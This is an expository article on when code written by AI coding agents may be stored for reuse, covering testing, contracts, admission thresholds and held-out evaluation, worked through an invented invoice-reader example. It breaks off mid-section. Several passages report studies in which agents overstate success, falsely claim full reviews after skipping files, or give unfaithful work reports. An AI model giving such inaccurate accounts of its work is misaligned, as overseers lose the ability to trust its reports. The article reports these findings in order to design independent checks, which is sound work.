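# Deciding when code written by AI agents may be reused: testing, provenance and rollback

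## The decision to keep generated code for reuse

A coding agent is a language model that calls software tools in a loop. It reads a request, edits a file or runs a command, and uses the output to choose its next step. Much of what it produces is code, and most of that code is used only once. Sometimes the agent or the people running it save a function or script so that later tasks can call it. This saved code is called a generated tool. (Many papers call it a "skill", a word that also covers written instructions.) The library is the store of tools that agents may call, including its version history.

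A test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Programmers keep their code in a version-control system, which records each saved change as a commit, including which lines changed, who changed them and when. The commits in sequence form the version history, from which anyone can recover earlier versions of the code. A hash is a short string computed from the contents of a file. Changing even one character almost certainly changes the hash, so two people can confirm that they have the same file by comparing hashes. This matters for reuse because a test result applies only to the exact code that ran, not to an edited version.

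Suppose a firm receives 400 supplier invoices a month, and someone asks an agent to enter one of them, for 1,240.50 euros, into the accounts. The agent writes a short function that takes the invoice file and returns the supplier's name, the total and the due date. It runs the function, gets 1,240.50, and reports that the invoice reader works. The function deletes commas to turn the printed total into a number, which is correct for this invoice. But many European suppliers would print the same sum as 1.240,50, which the function would convert to 1.24 euros, and it would convert 980,00 to 98,000.

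### Three separate decisions

To accept the answer to this one task, a clerk only needs to check that the figure in the accounts matches the figure on the invoice. The comma fault does no harm here, and the clerk is right to accept the result.

Admission is the decision to put a tool into the library for trial use. Admitting a tool means claiming that it will work on inputs nobody has tried yet. The tool also needs a written statement of what it accepts and returns (its contract), because a later agent will often choose it by its description and never read the code.

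The next decision is whether to promote the tool from trial use to trusted use, which means letting other tasks depend on it. Suppose the firm builds a payment scheduler and a cash forecast on top of the invoice reader, and neither checks the invoices again. The firm is now relying on the tool to keep working when suppliers change their layouts, on somebody noticing if it stops, and on being able to return to an earlier version and correct the payments. An afternoon of checking would be excessive for one invoice, but it is a small effort for a tool that other tasks depend on.

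A good outcome on one of these decisions does not settle the others. Code that is not worth keeping can still return a right answer, and a caller can get a wrong answer from good code by passing it the wrong input.

### From Voyager to packaged skills

The early systems mostly used a single check for all three decisions. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an agent that plays the video game Minecraft by writing programs. GPT-4 wrote a program for a task such as crafting a stone shovel, ran it in the game, and revised it using error messages and feedback from the game. A second instance of GPT-4 judged from the resulting game state whether the task had succeeded. If it judged the task successful, the agent saved the program in a library under a description of what it did, and later programs could use it. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moved on to another task.

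Voyager's library was useful even to a different agent. AutoGPT completed none of four unfamiliar tasks on its own, but with the library it completed three of them at least once in three attempts. The check also mattered, since Voyager discovered 73 percent fewer distinct items without it. But it tested only one outcome in one game world, and the same model wrote the program and checked it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the check sometimes failed. They give an example of a false rejection, in which the model turned away a sound program because it did not recognise spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. Missed defects, where a faulty program passes the check, are harder to collect as examples because nothing marks them at the time.

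In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) divided the work between two models. GPT-4, the more expensive model, wrote a Python function from three worked examples, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the cheaper one, called that function on the remaining problems. On a meeting-scheduling task, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 18.9 percent to 100 percent, which helps explain why people want to keep generated code. GPT-4 also wrote the tests, from three further examples. When a test failed, it could correct only the call inside the test, not the function. Repeated failure ended the attempt, so the step could reject a tool, but Cai and colleagues found that it served mainly to supply examples of how to call one. They also found that good code could give wrong answers when a model passed it the wrong input. On a bracket-matching task, GPT-4 sometimes closed brackets itself before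 passing the text to the function, and it scored 87.5 percent, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 92.2 percent with the same tool.

In the same year, *CREATOR* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2023) had ChatGPT write a tool for each problem, decide how to call it, run it, and repair it only if execution raised an error. On a set of word problems about tables, the best configuration gave a valid answer in 100 percent of cases and a correct one in 94.7 percent, so roughly one answer in twenty was wrong without raising an error. The survey *What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024) adds that the tool-maker tasks were of limited difficulty, since every example in a task needed the same single tool, and that CREATOR produced repetitive tools. The successors it lists, CRAFT, ReGAL and TroVE, tried to produce fewer, more general tools.

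By 2025 and 2026, the stored unit had grown from a function to a package, a folder containing an instruction file, conventionally named SKILL.md, and often scripts, templates or reference documents. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists five public platforms, the largest with more than 700,000 skills and the smallest with more than 40,000. Research on skills has grown too. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) covers 124 papers on skill libraries that change over time, of which two date from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from 2026, up to the cut-off of 31 May. These counts probably exaggerate the increase, because Li does not claim to be exhaustive, used search terms such as "SKILL.md" that favour recent work, and included skills made of plain text or model weights. The set also has no papers from 2024, although ReGAL and TroVE appeared that year. Even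 allowing for these limits, most of the work is very new.

### Why the author's own report is weak evidence

An agent's assurance that its own tool works is weak evidence, even though the agent has read the task, run the code and can usually explain clearly what it did. The same mistaken assumption can cause both the error in the tool and the agent's failure to detect it. If the agent wrote the invoice reader on the assumption that commas only separate thousands, it will probably write its tests on the same assumption. The tests will then pass despite the error, and the agent will truthfully report that they passed.

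How little depends on one comparison: how often the agent reports success when the tool is sound, against how often it does so when the tool is faulty. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 of every 100 new tools are sound, and that the agent reports success on 95 percent of the sound ones and 85 percent of the faulty ones. The share of sound tools among those with a success report is then

0.70 × 0.95 / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.85) ≈ 0.72.

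The report has raised the estimated probability that the tool is sound from 70 percent to 72 percent. A separate check that also passes 95 percent of sound tools but only 20 percent of faulty ones would raise it to about 92 percent.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 runs on 50 tasks with four models. One model submitted its work in every trial, but an external check found 44 percent of the tasks resolved, so the fact that it had submitted gave no information about whether a task was resolved. Jarmak's rule for such systems is that a worker's report can only mark an attempt as ready for checking, and that completion requires evidence observed by someone or something other than the worker.

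Evidence that confidence in code can be a poor guide to its correctness predates coding agents. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave security-related programming tasks to 47 people, most of them students, 33 of whom had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. The assisted group wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks analysed. On the database task, for instance, 36 percent of them left an opening for SQL injection (an attack in which user input runs as a database command), against 7 percent of the others. Yet on every task the assisted group rated its answers as more secure on average. One participant wrote tests for a message-signing function, saw them pass, and submitted code that was correct but insecure. The sample is small, the model is long obsolete, and when Perry and colleagues pooled all the tasks in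 one regression, the assistant's effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). However, recent studies find similar overconfidence in what agents report about their own work.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared a sample of 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents with the logs of what the agents had done. In 162 of the reports (37 percent), at least one claim contradicted the log or went beyond what it supported. They also analysed 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them. Of these, 69 percent overstated the success of the task. In one case, an agent added calls to set up missing database tables and said that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its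 routine only after the user challenged it, and found that the routine was discarding every database statement because each chunk of text began with a comment. A report can misdescribe good code, so the 37 percent does not measure how often the code was faulty. It does mean that an agent's statement that it ran a check cannot replace the record of the check.

A more controlled experiment had a similar result. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files with planted defects, including the code of a billing service. A file counted as covered if even one line found only in that file had reached the model. By this lenient measure, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, and in 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs the agent either claimed a full review or did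 not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file. The false claim need not be the cause, since an agent that skips files will miss defects whatever it writes afterwards. But a person who has only the final response cannot tell a false claim of a full review from a true one. Because the agents were reviewing files rather than writing tools, the result is at least as relevant to agents that check tools as to agents that write them.

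Asking the agent how sure it is helps somewhat. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour and colleagues (2026) compared agents' predicted success rates with their actual rates, and every agent overestimated. The actual rates were 35 percent for GPT-5.2 Codex, 27 percent for Opus 4.5 and 22 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. These models are no longer the newest, and better ones will succeed more often, but that alone would not make their estimates accurate. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence, and suggests that an agent already committed to an action has an incentive to justify it. In the same experiments, however, the confidence scores were useful for ranking cases. A team could reasonably use an agent's doubts to decide which tools to examine first, though the agent's confidence in a tool doesn't justify leaving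 it unexamined.

### What reuse does to a defect

Even an honest and well-informed report from the agent would cover only what it tried, and solving one task tests the code on only one or a few inputs. A tool can solve the task it was written for and fail on others of the same kind, as Cai and colleagues saw when a weaker model made the tools.

Saving code for reuse also repeats any fault in it. Suppose that 5 percent of the invented firm's invoices use the decimal comma. If the invoice reader had been thrown away after one use, it would have processed a single invoice, and a clerk would have looked at the result. As a library tool, it gets 20 totals wrong every month. The scheduler pays those amounts and the forecast includes them, with no sign of an error at either step. Voyager's agent built new programs out of old ones, so a fault in an early program could affect every program built on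 it. Correcting the fault late can break a later program that had been working, because the agent that wrote it may have compensated for the wrong output without recording that it did so.

Reuse can also make defects easier to find and fix. They have more chances to show in a tool with many callers, and one correction fixes the tool for every caller, whereas an agent that writes new code for every task makes new mistakes that nobody collects. This advantage depends on someone checking the results and knowing which tasks called which version. Otherwise, the library mostly keeps errors around for longer. *SoK*, a review of agent skills by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), cites a benchmark result consistent with this, in which curated skills raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that agents generated for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. The loss is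 small and averages over good and bad skills, not all of which contain code. Still, if generated skills were generally fit to keep unchanged, one would expect a gain.

### The order of the work

A team that wants to keep generated code first decides how much evidence a given tool needs, based on what the tool may touch and how much harm a mistake could do. It tests the tool on inputs that the author never saw, runs automatic checks, and then has someone other than the author review it. The checks come before the review so that the reviewer spends no time on tools that a machine can reject. The team records where the tool came from, which exact version it checked and what the checks found. It can then admit the tool for trial use and later promote it to trusted use if it works reliably. Trusted tools need checking again whenever their inputs, the software they rely on or the models that call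 them change. If a tool turns out to be faulty, the team withdraws it and undoes its effects as far as it can. The team has to prepare for withdrawal before the first trusted call, because restoring an old version of an invoice reader does not recover a payment that has already gone out.

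## Setting how much evidence a tool needs

Before anyone tests a generated tool, the team has to decide whether the code is worth keeping, write its contract, and settle how sure it wants to be before other tasks may call the tool. If the team sets this standard of evidence after watching 19 of 20 tests pass, it can easily persuade itself that the twentieth didn't matter, even though it would have found it much harder to argue for allowing one failure in twenty before the tests ran.

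### Is the code worth keeping?

Testing a tool for reuse is often not worthwhile, because nobody will call it again. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) compares ways of generating tools for scientific questions, and with the baseline methods most tools were called only once or twice. In *VESTA* (2026), an agent that writes its own functions for statistical analysis called each one 1.87 times on average within a single problem. Both counts come from benchmarks, which lack recurring office work such as a monthly batch of invoices, so they may understate reuse in an office. *Beyond Static Tools* proposes storing smaller, more general operations, such as unit conversions, and with this method many tools were used 10 to 50 times. Some of the low reuse therefore seems to come from saving whole scripts written for a single task.

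Writing a tool now costs little compared with having a person check it. *ToolSmith* (2026) reports model fees of $41.44 for 264 tools that passed its verification, or about 16 cents each. In *AgentProofBench* (2026), agents wrote reusable programs that check whether a task on a website has succeeded. Such a program recovered its cost after a median of 12 uses when it replaced case-by-case judgments by a cheaper model, and 10 when it replaced those of a more expensive one. Those counts cover model fees only. If a person spends $80 worth of time checking a tool that saves $0.50 per call, the tool needs 160 calls to cover the checking. The invented firm, with its 400 invoices a month, would reach that number in about 12 days.

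A stored tool can also add work when nobody needs it. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) examined three systems for web agents and found that giving an agent tools generally increased the amount of text the model had to process. Only the system with a few simple tools per website finished its tasks in fewer steps. The one with a very large library took more steps, partly because the agent had to search the library and choose a tool.

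*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared reuse with fresh code on 654 office tasks, using the models Opus-4.8 and GPT-5.5. In one condition the agents had only a command line. In another they also had a permanent directory and instructions that encouraged them to store tools there for later tasks. The agents created 75 tools and used 42 of them in a later task, but storing tools did not detectably raise scores. With Opus-4.8, calls to stored tools succeeded about as often as fresh commands. With GPT-5.5 they succeeded less often (80.1 against 86.2 percent on one benchmark, 83.7 against 88.3 on the other). A call counted as successful if it reported no failure, so these rates do not measure correct answers. The tasks also varied a good deal, so the tools had less chance to help than a tool for reading similar invoices would have. Still, the result is a reason to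 keep code only when someone can name the repeated work it will do.

### Writing fresh code each time

A new script for each invoice would confine any defect to that invoice, but each script would be untested. A hundred good results from a hundred different scripts are weak evidence that the next script will work, whereas a stored tool accumulates a record of tests.

Treude (2026), in *Disposable Implementations*, examines the case for replacing whole systems with fresh code. Old code accumulates awkward workarounds, and now that agents can write code with little effort, generating a clean replacement from the current requirements and tests may take less work than having an agent work through the old version. But old code can contain knowledge that nobody wrote down. Treude imagines a service in which someone added a safeguard for retried transactions after an incident, without documenting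 or testing it. A replacement built from the documents and tests would omit the safeguard and still pass every check.

Treude found two published cases of regenerated code and concludes that neither shows repeated regeneration to be safe or economical. In one, a team deleted a 239-line module and had Claude Opus 5.5 rebuild it three times from records of its purpose, decisions and public behaviour. All three versions passed the 37 evaluations, but the records ran to 805 lines, 3.4 times the size of the module, and someone has to keep them correct. In the other, larger case, agents replaced 86 services with a single program, and the team had to discard the first generated test suite because it checked nothing. Regeneration seems to move effort from the code to the contract and the tests, so a team that regenerates code needs both at least as much as a team that stores tools.

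Storing a tool does not guarantee that agents will use it. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures reuse with a benchmark called RepoReuse, which has 75 chains of five tasks each, set in five established Python libraries. Each task asks for a new module with three functions and starts in a fresh agent session, with the files from earlier tasks in place. The instructions list the functions that the agent wrote in earlier tasks and encourage it to reuse them, but they do not name the useful functions already in the library. Each task has a reference solution, and the reuse rate is the share of the existing functions called in that solution that the agent's code also calls. Four models, each running in two harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), produced 3,000 task attempts.

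Agents reused 83.9 percent of their own relevant functions in the second task of a chain and 69.1 percent in the fifth, though they had nearly always opened the code. They read fewer of the library's own functions as the chain went on, from 83.6 percent of the relevant ones in the first task to 35.4 percent in the fifth. By the end, 50.8 percent of the chains contained a function that largely rewrote an existing one, up from 13.8 percent after the first task, while the share of tests passed barely changed. In one chain, an agent wrote a function that centres numbers within groups. In the next task, it read that function in full, then wrote the same logic again in 262 lines, where the reference solution used 68, and passed all ten tests.

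The measure is somewhat strict, since a good solution might reasonably call different functions from the reference. The duplicates are harder to justify. If the invented firm's agents keep writing their own invoice readers instead of using the stored one, correcting the decimal-comma fault in the library won't correct it in the copies. The team's estimate of future uses should therefore count the calls agents are likely to make, which may be far fewer than the tasks the tool would suit.

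### Writing the contract

In RepoReuse, Ma and colleagues found that an agent reused more of its own functions when given a short description of them. They tested one combination of model and harness under three conditions. The agent reused 30.0 percent of its functions with no information about earlier work, 67.8 percent with a list of their names, inputs, return values and behaviour, and 29.2 percent with their complete source code pasted in. The list also came with extra encouragement to reuse, which may explain part of the increase. But such a list makes up most of a tool's contract, and later agents seem to act on that part of the tool.

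Jiang and colleagues define the callable interface of a skill as its name, its parameters and what it returns, and they add a condition for when the skill applies. A tool that touches files or money needs more than that. A contract for the invented invoice reader might look like this:

| Part of the contract | Invented invoice reader |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Reads one supplier invoice per call; not for credit notes or payment reminders |
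| Input | A PDF file with selectable text, up to 10 MB |
| Number formats | Accepts both 1,240.50 and 1.240,50 |
| Returned fields | Supplier's name, total as a decimal number, due date as year-month-day |
| Errors | If a field is missing or a number has two readings (1.240 could be 1240 or 1.24), returns an error naming the field, and no total |
| Files | Reads only the file named in the call; writes and deletes nothing |
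| Network access | None |
| Evidence for admission | No wrong total without an error, on invoices that the author never saw, including some with decimal commas |

The line on errors probably prevents the most damage. If the invoice reader returns an error, the payment scheduler stops and a clerk looks at the invoice, but a wrong total goes straight through. The firm can enforce the lines on files and network access without trusting the code, by running the tool where it has no network connection and can open only one file. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of skill packages, requires each task to make a similar declaration of no network access, open access, or a list of permitted hosts. Its loading program rejects an empty list.

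The purpose line also needs to state when the tool is unsuitable. Li and colleagues found that skills which helped on average made results worse on 13 of 87 tasks. In the cases they examined, the common cause was a skill that prescribed one correct procedure without stating when it was unsuitable. They suggest that skill authors also declare a skill's expected cost and a simpler method to fall back on.

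Generated code usually exists before anyone thinks of a contract, and it is then easy to write the contract by describing the code. For the invoice reader, that would write the comma fault into the specification as "totals in English number format". This contract might be acceptable for a firm with only British suppliers, but somebody who knows the suppliers should decide that before the tests run. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, propose that a person approve a "Verification Contract" before any code exists, so that the agent cannot shape the claims to fit what it built. For each requirement, the contract lists guarantees that a test could refute, the kind of evidence each guarantee needs, and any open questions. In their example, the requirement is that users can read only their own documents, and the open question is whether an administrator may read everyone's.

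In Sion and April's experiments on independent checking, the checkers were given a plain specification, so the results don't show how much a Verification Contract helps. The case for the contract rests on the reasoning behind it and on older practice. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, already bases the amount of checking, and how independent it must be, on the level assigned to the software. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) proposes something similar for agents' code, with lightweight automatic checks for routine changes, and more realistic tests and more human attention where the consequences are serious or hard to reverse.

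### A rule for admission

A simple comparison turns this into a number. A tool is worth admitting when

uses × saving per use − cost of checking > probability of a defect × loss until someone finds it.

Suppose the invented firm expects to call the invoice reader 2,000 times, which is five months of invoices. Each call saves $0.50 over writing fresh code, and checking the tool costs $80, so the left side is 2,000 × $0.50 − $80 = $920. If the tool has the comma fault, 5 percent of calls will return a wrong total. Suppose the firm would notice the fault after 1,000 calls, and each wrong total costs $200 in wrong payments, correspondence and staff time. The loss is then 0.05 × 1,000 × $200 = $10,000, and the firm may admit the tool if the probability of a defect is below 920 / 10,000, or 9.2 percent.

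That probability has to come from the checks and the review. In the earlier example, which uses invented figures, a tool still has a 28 percent chance of being faulty after the agent reports success, three times the limit. The separate check lowers that to 8.3 percent, just under the limit.

The limit moves a long way with what the tool can do and how quickly someone would notice a fault:

| Version of the invented tool | Loss until found | Highest acceptable probability of a defect |
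|---|---|---|
| Reads invoices; fault found after 1,000 calls | $10,000 | 9.2% |
| Reads invoices; monthly check finds the fault after 400 calls | $4,000 | 23% |
| Also sends the payments; each wrong one costs $2,000 | $100,000 | 0.92% |
| Can delete the accounts; one deletion costs $250,000 | $250,000 | 0.37% |

More checking may not make the last two versions worth using. The tool's whole benefit is $1,000, so spending that much on checking leaves nothing to gain. The firm would do better to remove the tool's power to pay or delete and let a separate, well-tested program handle payments. Treude reports a similar suggestion by Max Kanat-Alexander, who advises limiting the damage software can do, for instance by keeping it away from customer data, so that people can treat it as disposable. The loss also depends on whether the firm can undo an effect, since a payment that the bank will return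 costs the firm much less than one it cannot recover.

The inputs are guesses, and the number of uses is perhaps the easiest to exaggerate. With 500 calls instead of 2,000, the left side falls to $170. The comma fault could then cost at most 0.05 × 500 × $200 = $5,000, so the limit would be 170 / 5,000, or 3.4 percent. The rule can also be too strict, because it assumes that fresh code never causes a loss. If fresh scripts got 1 percent of totals wrong at the same $200, each use would carry an expected loss of $2, four times the assumed saving. Adding that $2 to the saving from a sound tool would raise the limit for 2,000 calls to about 49 percent. The rule also uses average losses, so a firm that could not survive losing $250,000 should require more certainty than the table specifies.

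The rule should include the cost of checking only while the firm can still decide not to check. Once the firm has spent the $80, the rule gives a limit of 10 percent. The change in the limit is small here, but it could be large when checks are expensive, and a team could be tempted to raise the limit after a disappointing result. It is safer to write the original limit into the contract.

### Does it matter who wrote the code?

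Some people would apply the same checks to all code, whoever wrote it. Barba (2026), in *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI*, argues that a test of a function's behaviour works equally well whether the function was written by a person, an agent, or an agent running on a model that has since been withdrawn. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) makes the same point about mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification. A uniform rule is also easier to apply because, as Jarmak notes, a single change can mix human scaffolding, generated code, generated tests and later human repairs. Jarmak also notes that a label showing where code came from does not establish that it is defective.

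Others demand more evidence for agents' code because they think it fails in different ways from code written by people. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as often syntactically correct but doing the wrong thing, or subtly insecure. *AIRA* (2026) hypothesises that models learn to write code that hides failures because human feedback in training may penalise a program that crashes more than one that returns a wrong result without warning. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* goes further and would treat all agent-generated code as potentially compromised.

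Developers seem inclined to give AI-written code extra scrutiny. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers and found that only 7 percent review changes with a lot of generated code roughly as they review any other change. Most of the 239 practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reported lower initial trust in changes written by AI. Both surveys rely on self-reports, which may differ from what developers do when they are busy.

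SkillsBench appears at first to support the stricter view. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. On three of those combinations, Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills. One session wrote a skill for a task without solving it, and a fresh session then attempted the task with that skill. Pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, while curated skills raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points. The benchmark's earlier figure for self-written skills was a loss of only 1.3 points, but *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) documents changes to the tasks between versions, so the larger loss does not show that agents have become worse at writing skills.

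The experiment also doesn't show that agents write worse code than people. In ten of twelve audited runs with two of the harnesses, the second session never opened the generated skill. The curated skills came from the top quarter for quality, whereas nobody selected among the agents' attempts. The benchmark screened the task instructions for machine-written text, but not the skills. One generated skill gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, and the agent reported a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. Ten days after the runs, the benchmark's maintainers changed the test to accept millimetres as well. The contract should have specified the unit. The experiment supports the narrower claim that unchecked skills that agents write for themselves can be worse than none.

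The disagreement shrinks if a team fixes the acceptable probability of a defect rather than the list of checks. Suppose a check passes 95 percent of sound tools and 20 percent of faulty ones. If 10 percent of one author's tools are faulty before the check, 2.3 percent of those that pass will be faulty. If 30 percent of another author's tools are faulty, 8.3 percent of those that pass will be. Both figures are below the invoice reader's limit of 9.2 percent, so the firm can treat the authors alike. Neither is low enough for the version that sends payments, where the second author's tools need considerably more evidence than the first's to meet the same standard.

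Quiet failures are a harder problem because they let more faulty tools pass the check. If half of the second author's faulty tools passed instead of a fifth, 18.4 percent of that author's accepted tools would be faulty. The remedy is to test for quiet failure, for example by giving the invoice reader a file with no total and seeing whether it returns one anyway. People also write code that hides errors, so there is little reason to limit this test to code written by agents.

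A team can use an author's track record to help set the starting estimate, the 10 or 30 percent in this example, and to help decide which tools to examine first. The record has to consist of faults that other people or independent checks found, and it should come from similar work, because a good record on invoice readers is weak evidence about code that deletes files. For an agent, the author includes the harness as well as the model. In SkillsBench, Claude Opus 4.7 with curated skills passed 61.2 percent of tasks in one harness and 53.1 percent in another.

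Such records are usually too short to be strong evidence. If a team has found no faults in 20 tools, the fault rate could still be almost 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Bringing that upper bound below 9.2 percent would take 32 tools without a known fault, and the team may well have a new model before it has that many comparable tools. The record then no longer applies, because it describes code that the old model wrote. The new model may make fewer mistakes on average but still make ones that the team's checks have never had to catch. Barba points out that the same prompt may produce different output next month, and Mak and colleagues warn that their own advice on choosing models may not carry over to later releases. For a tool already in the library, however, its own test results still apply because its code has not changed, even if the model that wrote it is gone.

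## Testing a tool on inputs its author did not see

A held-out test runs a tool on an input that its author did not use when writing it. In the most direct experiment so far, nearly every generated tool failed all of its held-out tests, while the sessions that produced the tools kept passing tasks.

### An experiment with 222 generated tools

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, used a benchmark called EvolveTool-Bench to examine what agents leave in their libraries. Each session is a fixed sequence of 11 tasks that share one library. The first three use tools that the benchmark supplies. Two need a capability that the library lacks, such as decoding an unfamiliar binary file format, so the agent has a reason to write a tool. Two more need the same capability again, one combines several capabilities, one returns to earlier behaviour after the library has changed, and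 two contain malformed or unusual inputs. The main analysis covered 51 automatically checked tasks per pass, drawn from eight of the nine sessions. The ninth was left out because its checks were incomplete.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy tested five ways of organising the work of the agents, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Two never added code to the library. In the other three, the agent either wrote a tool once and kept it, diagnosed and rewrote its tools, or decided before each task whether it needed a tool, as in CREATOR. On average, the agents passed between 29 and 36 percent of the checked tasks. Those limited to the supplied tools passed 34 percent, so writing tools made no clear difference, although the experiment could only have detected differences of about 8 to 13 points or more.

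Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then repeated the three tool-writing arrangements, this time saving the source code, and ran each tool on 10 to 22 held-out inputs for the capability its task required. Of 222 tools, 215 (96.8 percent) were wrong on every input. The seven exceptions all came from the arrangement modelled on CREATOR. Across the repeated sessions, agents passed 31 to 34 percent of their checked tasks. Task results could hardly have identified the faulty tools, since about two thirds of calls to existing tools occurred in failed tasks even when the agent had only the supplied tools.

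A faulty tool can escape notice, as a binary decoder did in a separate pilot with a Claude Sonnet model. The agent wrote the decoder and its tests, and the decoder scored 0.50 on them, while the session as a whole scored 95 percent. Two later tasks reused the decoder, and one of them passed. When the decoder was run on 12 held-out inputs, it got none right. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy concluded that it matched the structure of the examples the agent had seen without implementing the format. Haiku's decoder for the same format also got none of its 12 inputs right, although its only recorded reuse was in a task that passed.

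Tests that were impossible to pass would have produced the same zeros, so Kaliyev and Maryanskyy ran hand-written solutions through all 16 test suites. Every solution scored 1.00. The check also exposed two test entries that no tool could have passed, but repairing them changed no generated tool's score. Haiku's tool for checking records against a schema also passed its suite, with correct results on all held-out inputs in each of three repetitions.

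The 96.8 percent probably still overstates how bad the code was. Each tool was run on the tests for the capability behind its task, so a correct helper function that did only part of the job could have scored zero. A tool that returned the right values under unexpected field names would also have failed every test. The reference solution doesn't rule this out, because whoever wrote it knew the expected names. The tools came from three very similar repetitions of the same eight sessions, so they amount to far fewer than 222 independent observations. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy call the problem "silent rot", but on deliberately awkward inputs the tools crashed nearly half the time, which a caller would notice. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy also adapted the tool-writing methods from systems that originally had reference tests, so the result is weak evidence about those systems.

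### Results with stronger models

Haiku 4.5 is a poor guide to what the best current models can do. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents on computer-aided design. In one condition, Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 62 percent of 39 runs, and Sonnet 4.6 in all 39. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of EvolveTool-Bench with a 2026 frontier model.

The closest evidence comes from *Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested models from late 2025. It gave them a plain description of a need and asked them to devise both the interface and the code for a set of tools. The benchmark has 86 such sets and 9,441 tests. With up to ten steps to run and repair their code, Gemini 3 Flash produced tool servers that started and responded in 98 percent of cases, and GPT-5.1 did so in 94 percent. But only 25.5 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's tools and 24.6 percent of GPT-5.1's passed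 the strict tests, which include boundary cases and invalid inputs. (These figures come from the main results table, which the paper's text sometimes contradicts.) Some tools may have failed because the model guessed the interface wrong rather than because the logic was faulty.

Newer models given precise specifications do much better. In *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), agents built command-line applications from detailed descriptions. The applications written by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra passed 91.8 and 92.7 percent, respectively, of tests the agents had not seen. In the experiment by Sion and April, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services five times each, and all 15 programs passed every hidden test. The failure rate evidently depends on the model, the size of the job and how clearly the contract describes it. A team therefore can't take its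 own failure rate from a benchmark, and the 96.8 percent is certainly not an estimate of that rate.

### Kinds of test

Each kind of test can find faults that the others tend to miss. For the invented invoice reader, they might look like this:

| Kind of test | Invented invoice example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed example | The invoice for 1,240.50 returns 1240.50 | Faults in cases that somebody thought of |
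| Held-out case | Past invoices that the agent never saw, with totals from the accounts | Faults on ordinary inputs that the author did not foresee |
| Property that must always hold | The same amount printed as 1,240.50 and 1.240,50 gives the same total | Faults across thousands of generated inputs |
| Comparison with a trusted routine | The tool and the firm's old program agree on last month's invoices | Any difference, but no fault that both share |
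| Repeated run | The same file gives the same total 20 times | Dependence on the clock, chance or leftover files |
| Malformed input | A damaged PDF, or an invoice with no total | Crashes, endless loops and invented answers |
| Regression test | An invoice that once exposed a fault stays in the suite | The return of an old fault after a change |

Property tests are useful because nobody has to look up the right answer for each input. A short program can print 10,000 amounts in both formats, and the test would expose the comma fault at once. But a tool that always returned zero would pass this test, so the firm also needs some cases with known totals.

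Repeated runs matter more for a tool that calls a language model than for ordinary code, which should return the same result each time. Success on one attempt is a poor guide to how consistently such a tool succeeds. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower success rate than GPT-5.4 on single attempts at short coding tasks, but solved more of the tasks five times out of five.

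Fuzz testing means feeding a program large numbers of random or deliberately damaged inputs. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) used it to compare ten well-known Linux utilities with new versions that agents had written from the manuals, using Claude Opus 4.8. The agents' versions had 5 distinct failures and the human-written ones had 19. This is good evidence against assuming that agents' code is fragile, at least when people supervise a careful process. However, the tests counted only crashes and hangs, so even an invoice reader that returned 1.24 for every invoice would pass. The agents' file-transfer program avoided one of the original's crashes because it never set up support for international characters, but this also makes it silently discard non-English letters typed at its prompt.

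Regression tests become important once anyone starts repairing a tool. Shafique and colleagues found that changing one feature in the larger utilities often broke another that had been working. The agents generally noticed the breakage when an existing test covered the affected behaviour. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy propose monitoring a library in use by comparing held-out results between releases.

### How many cases are enough?

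Suppose a tool fails on a share *p* of the inputs it meets in use. The chance that *n* independent cases drawn from that use all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean results:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

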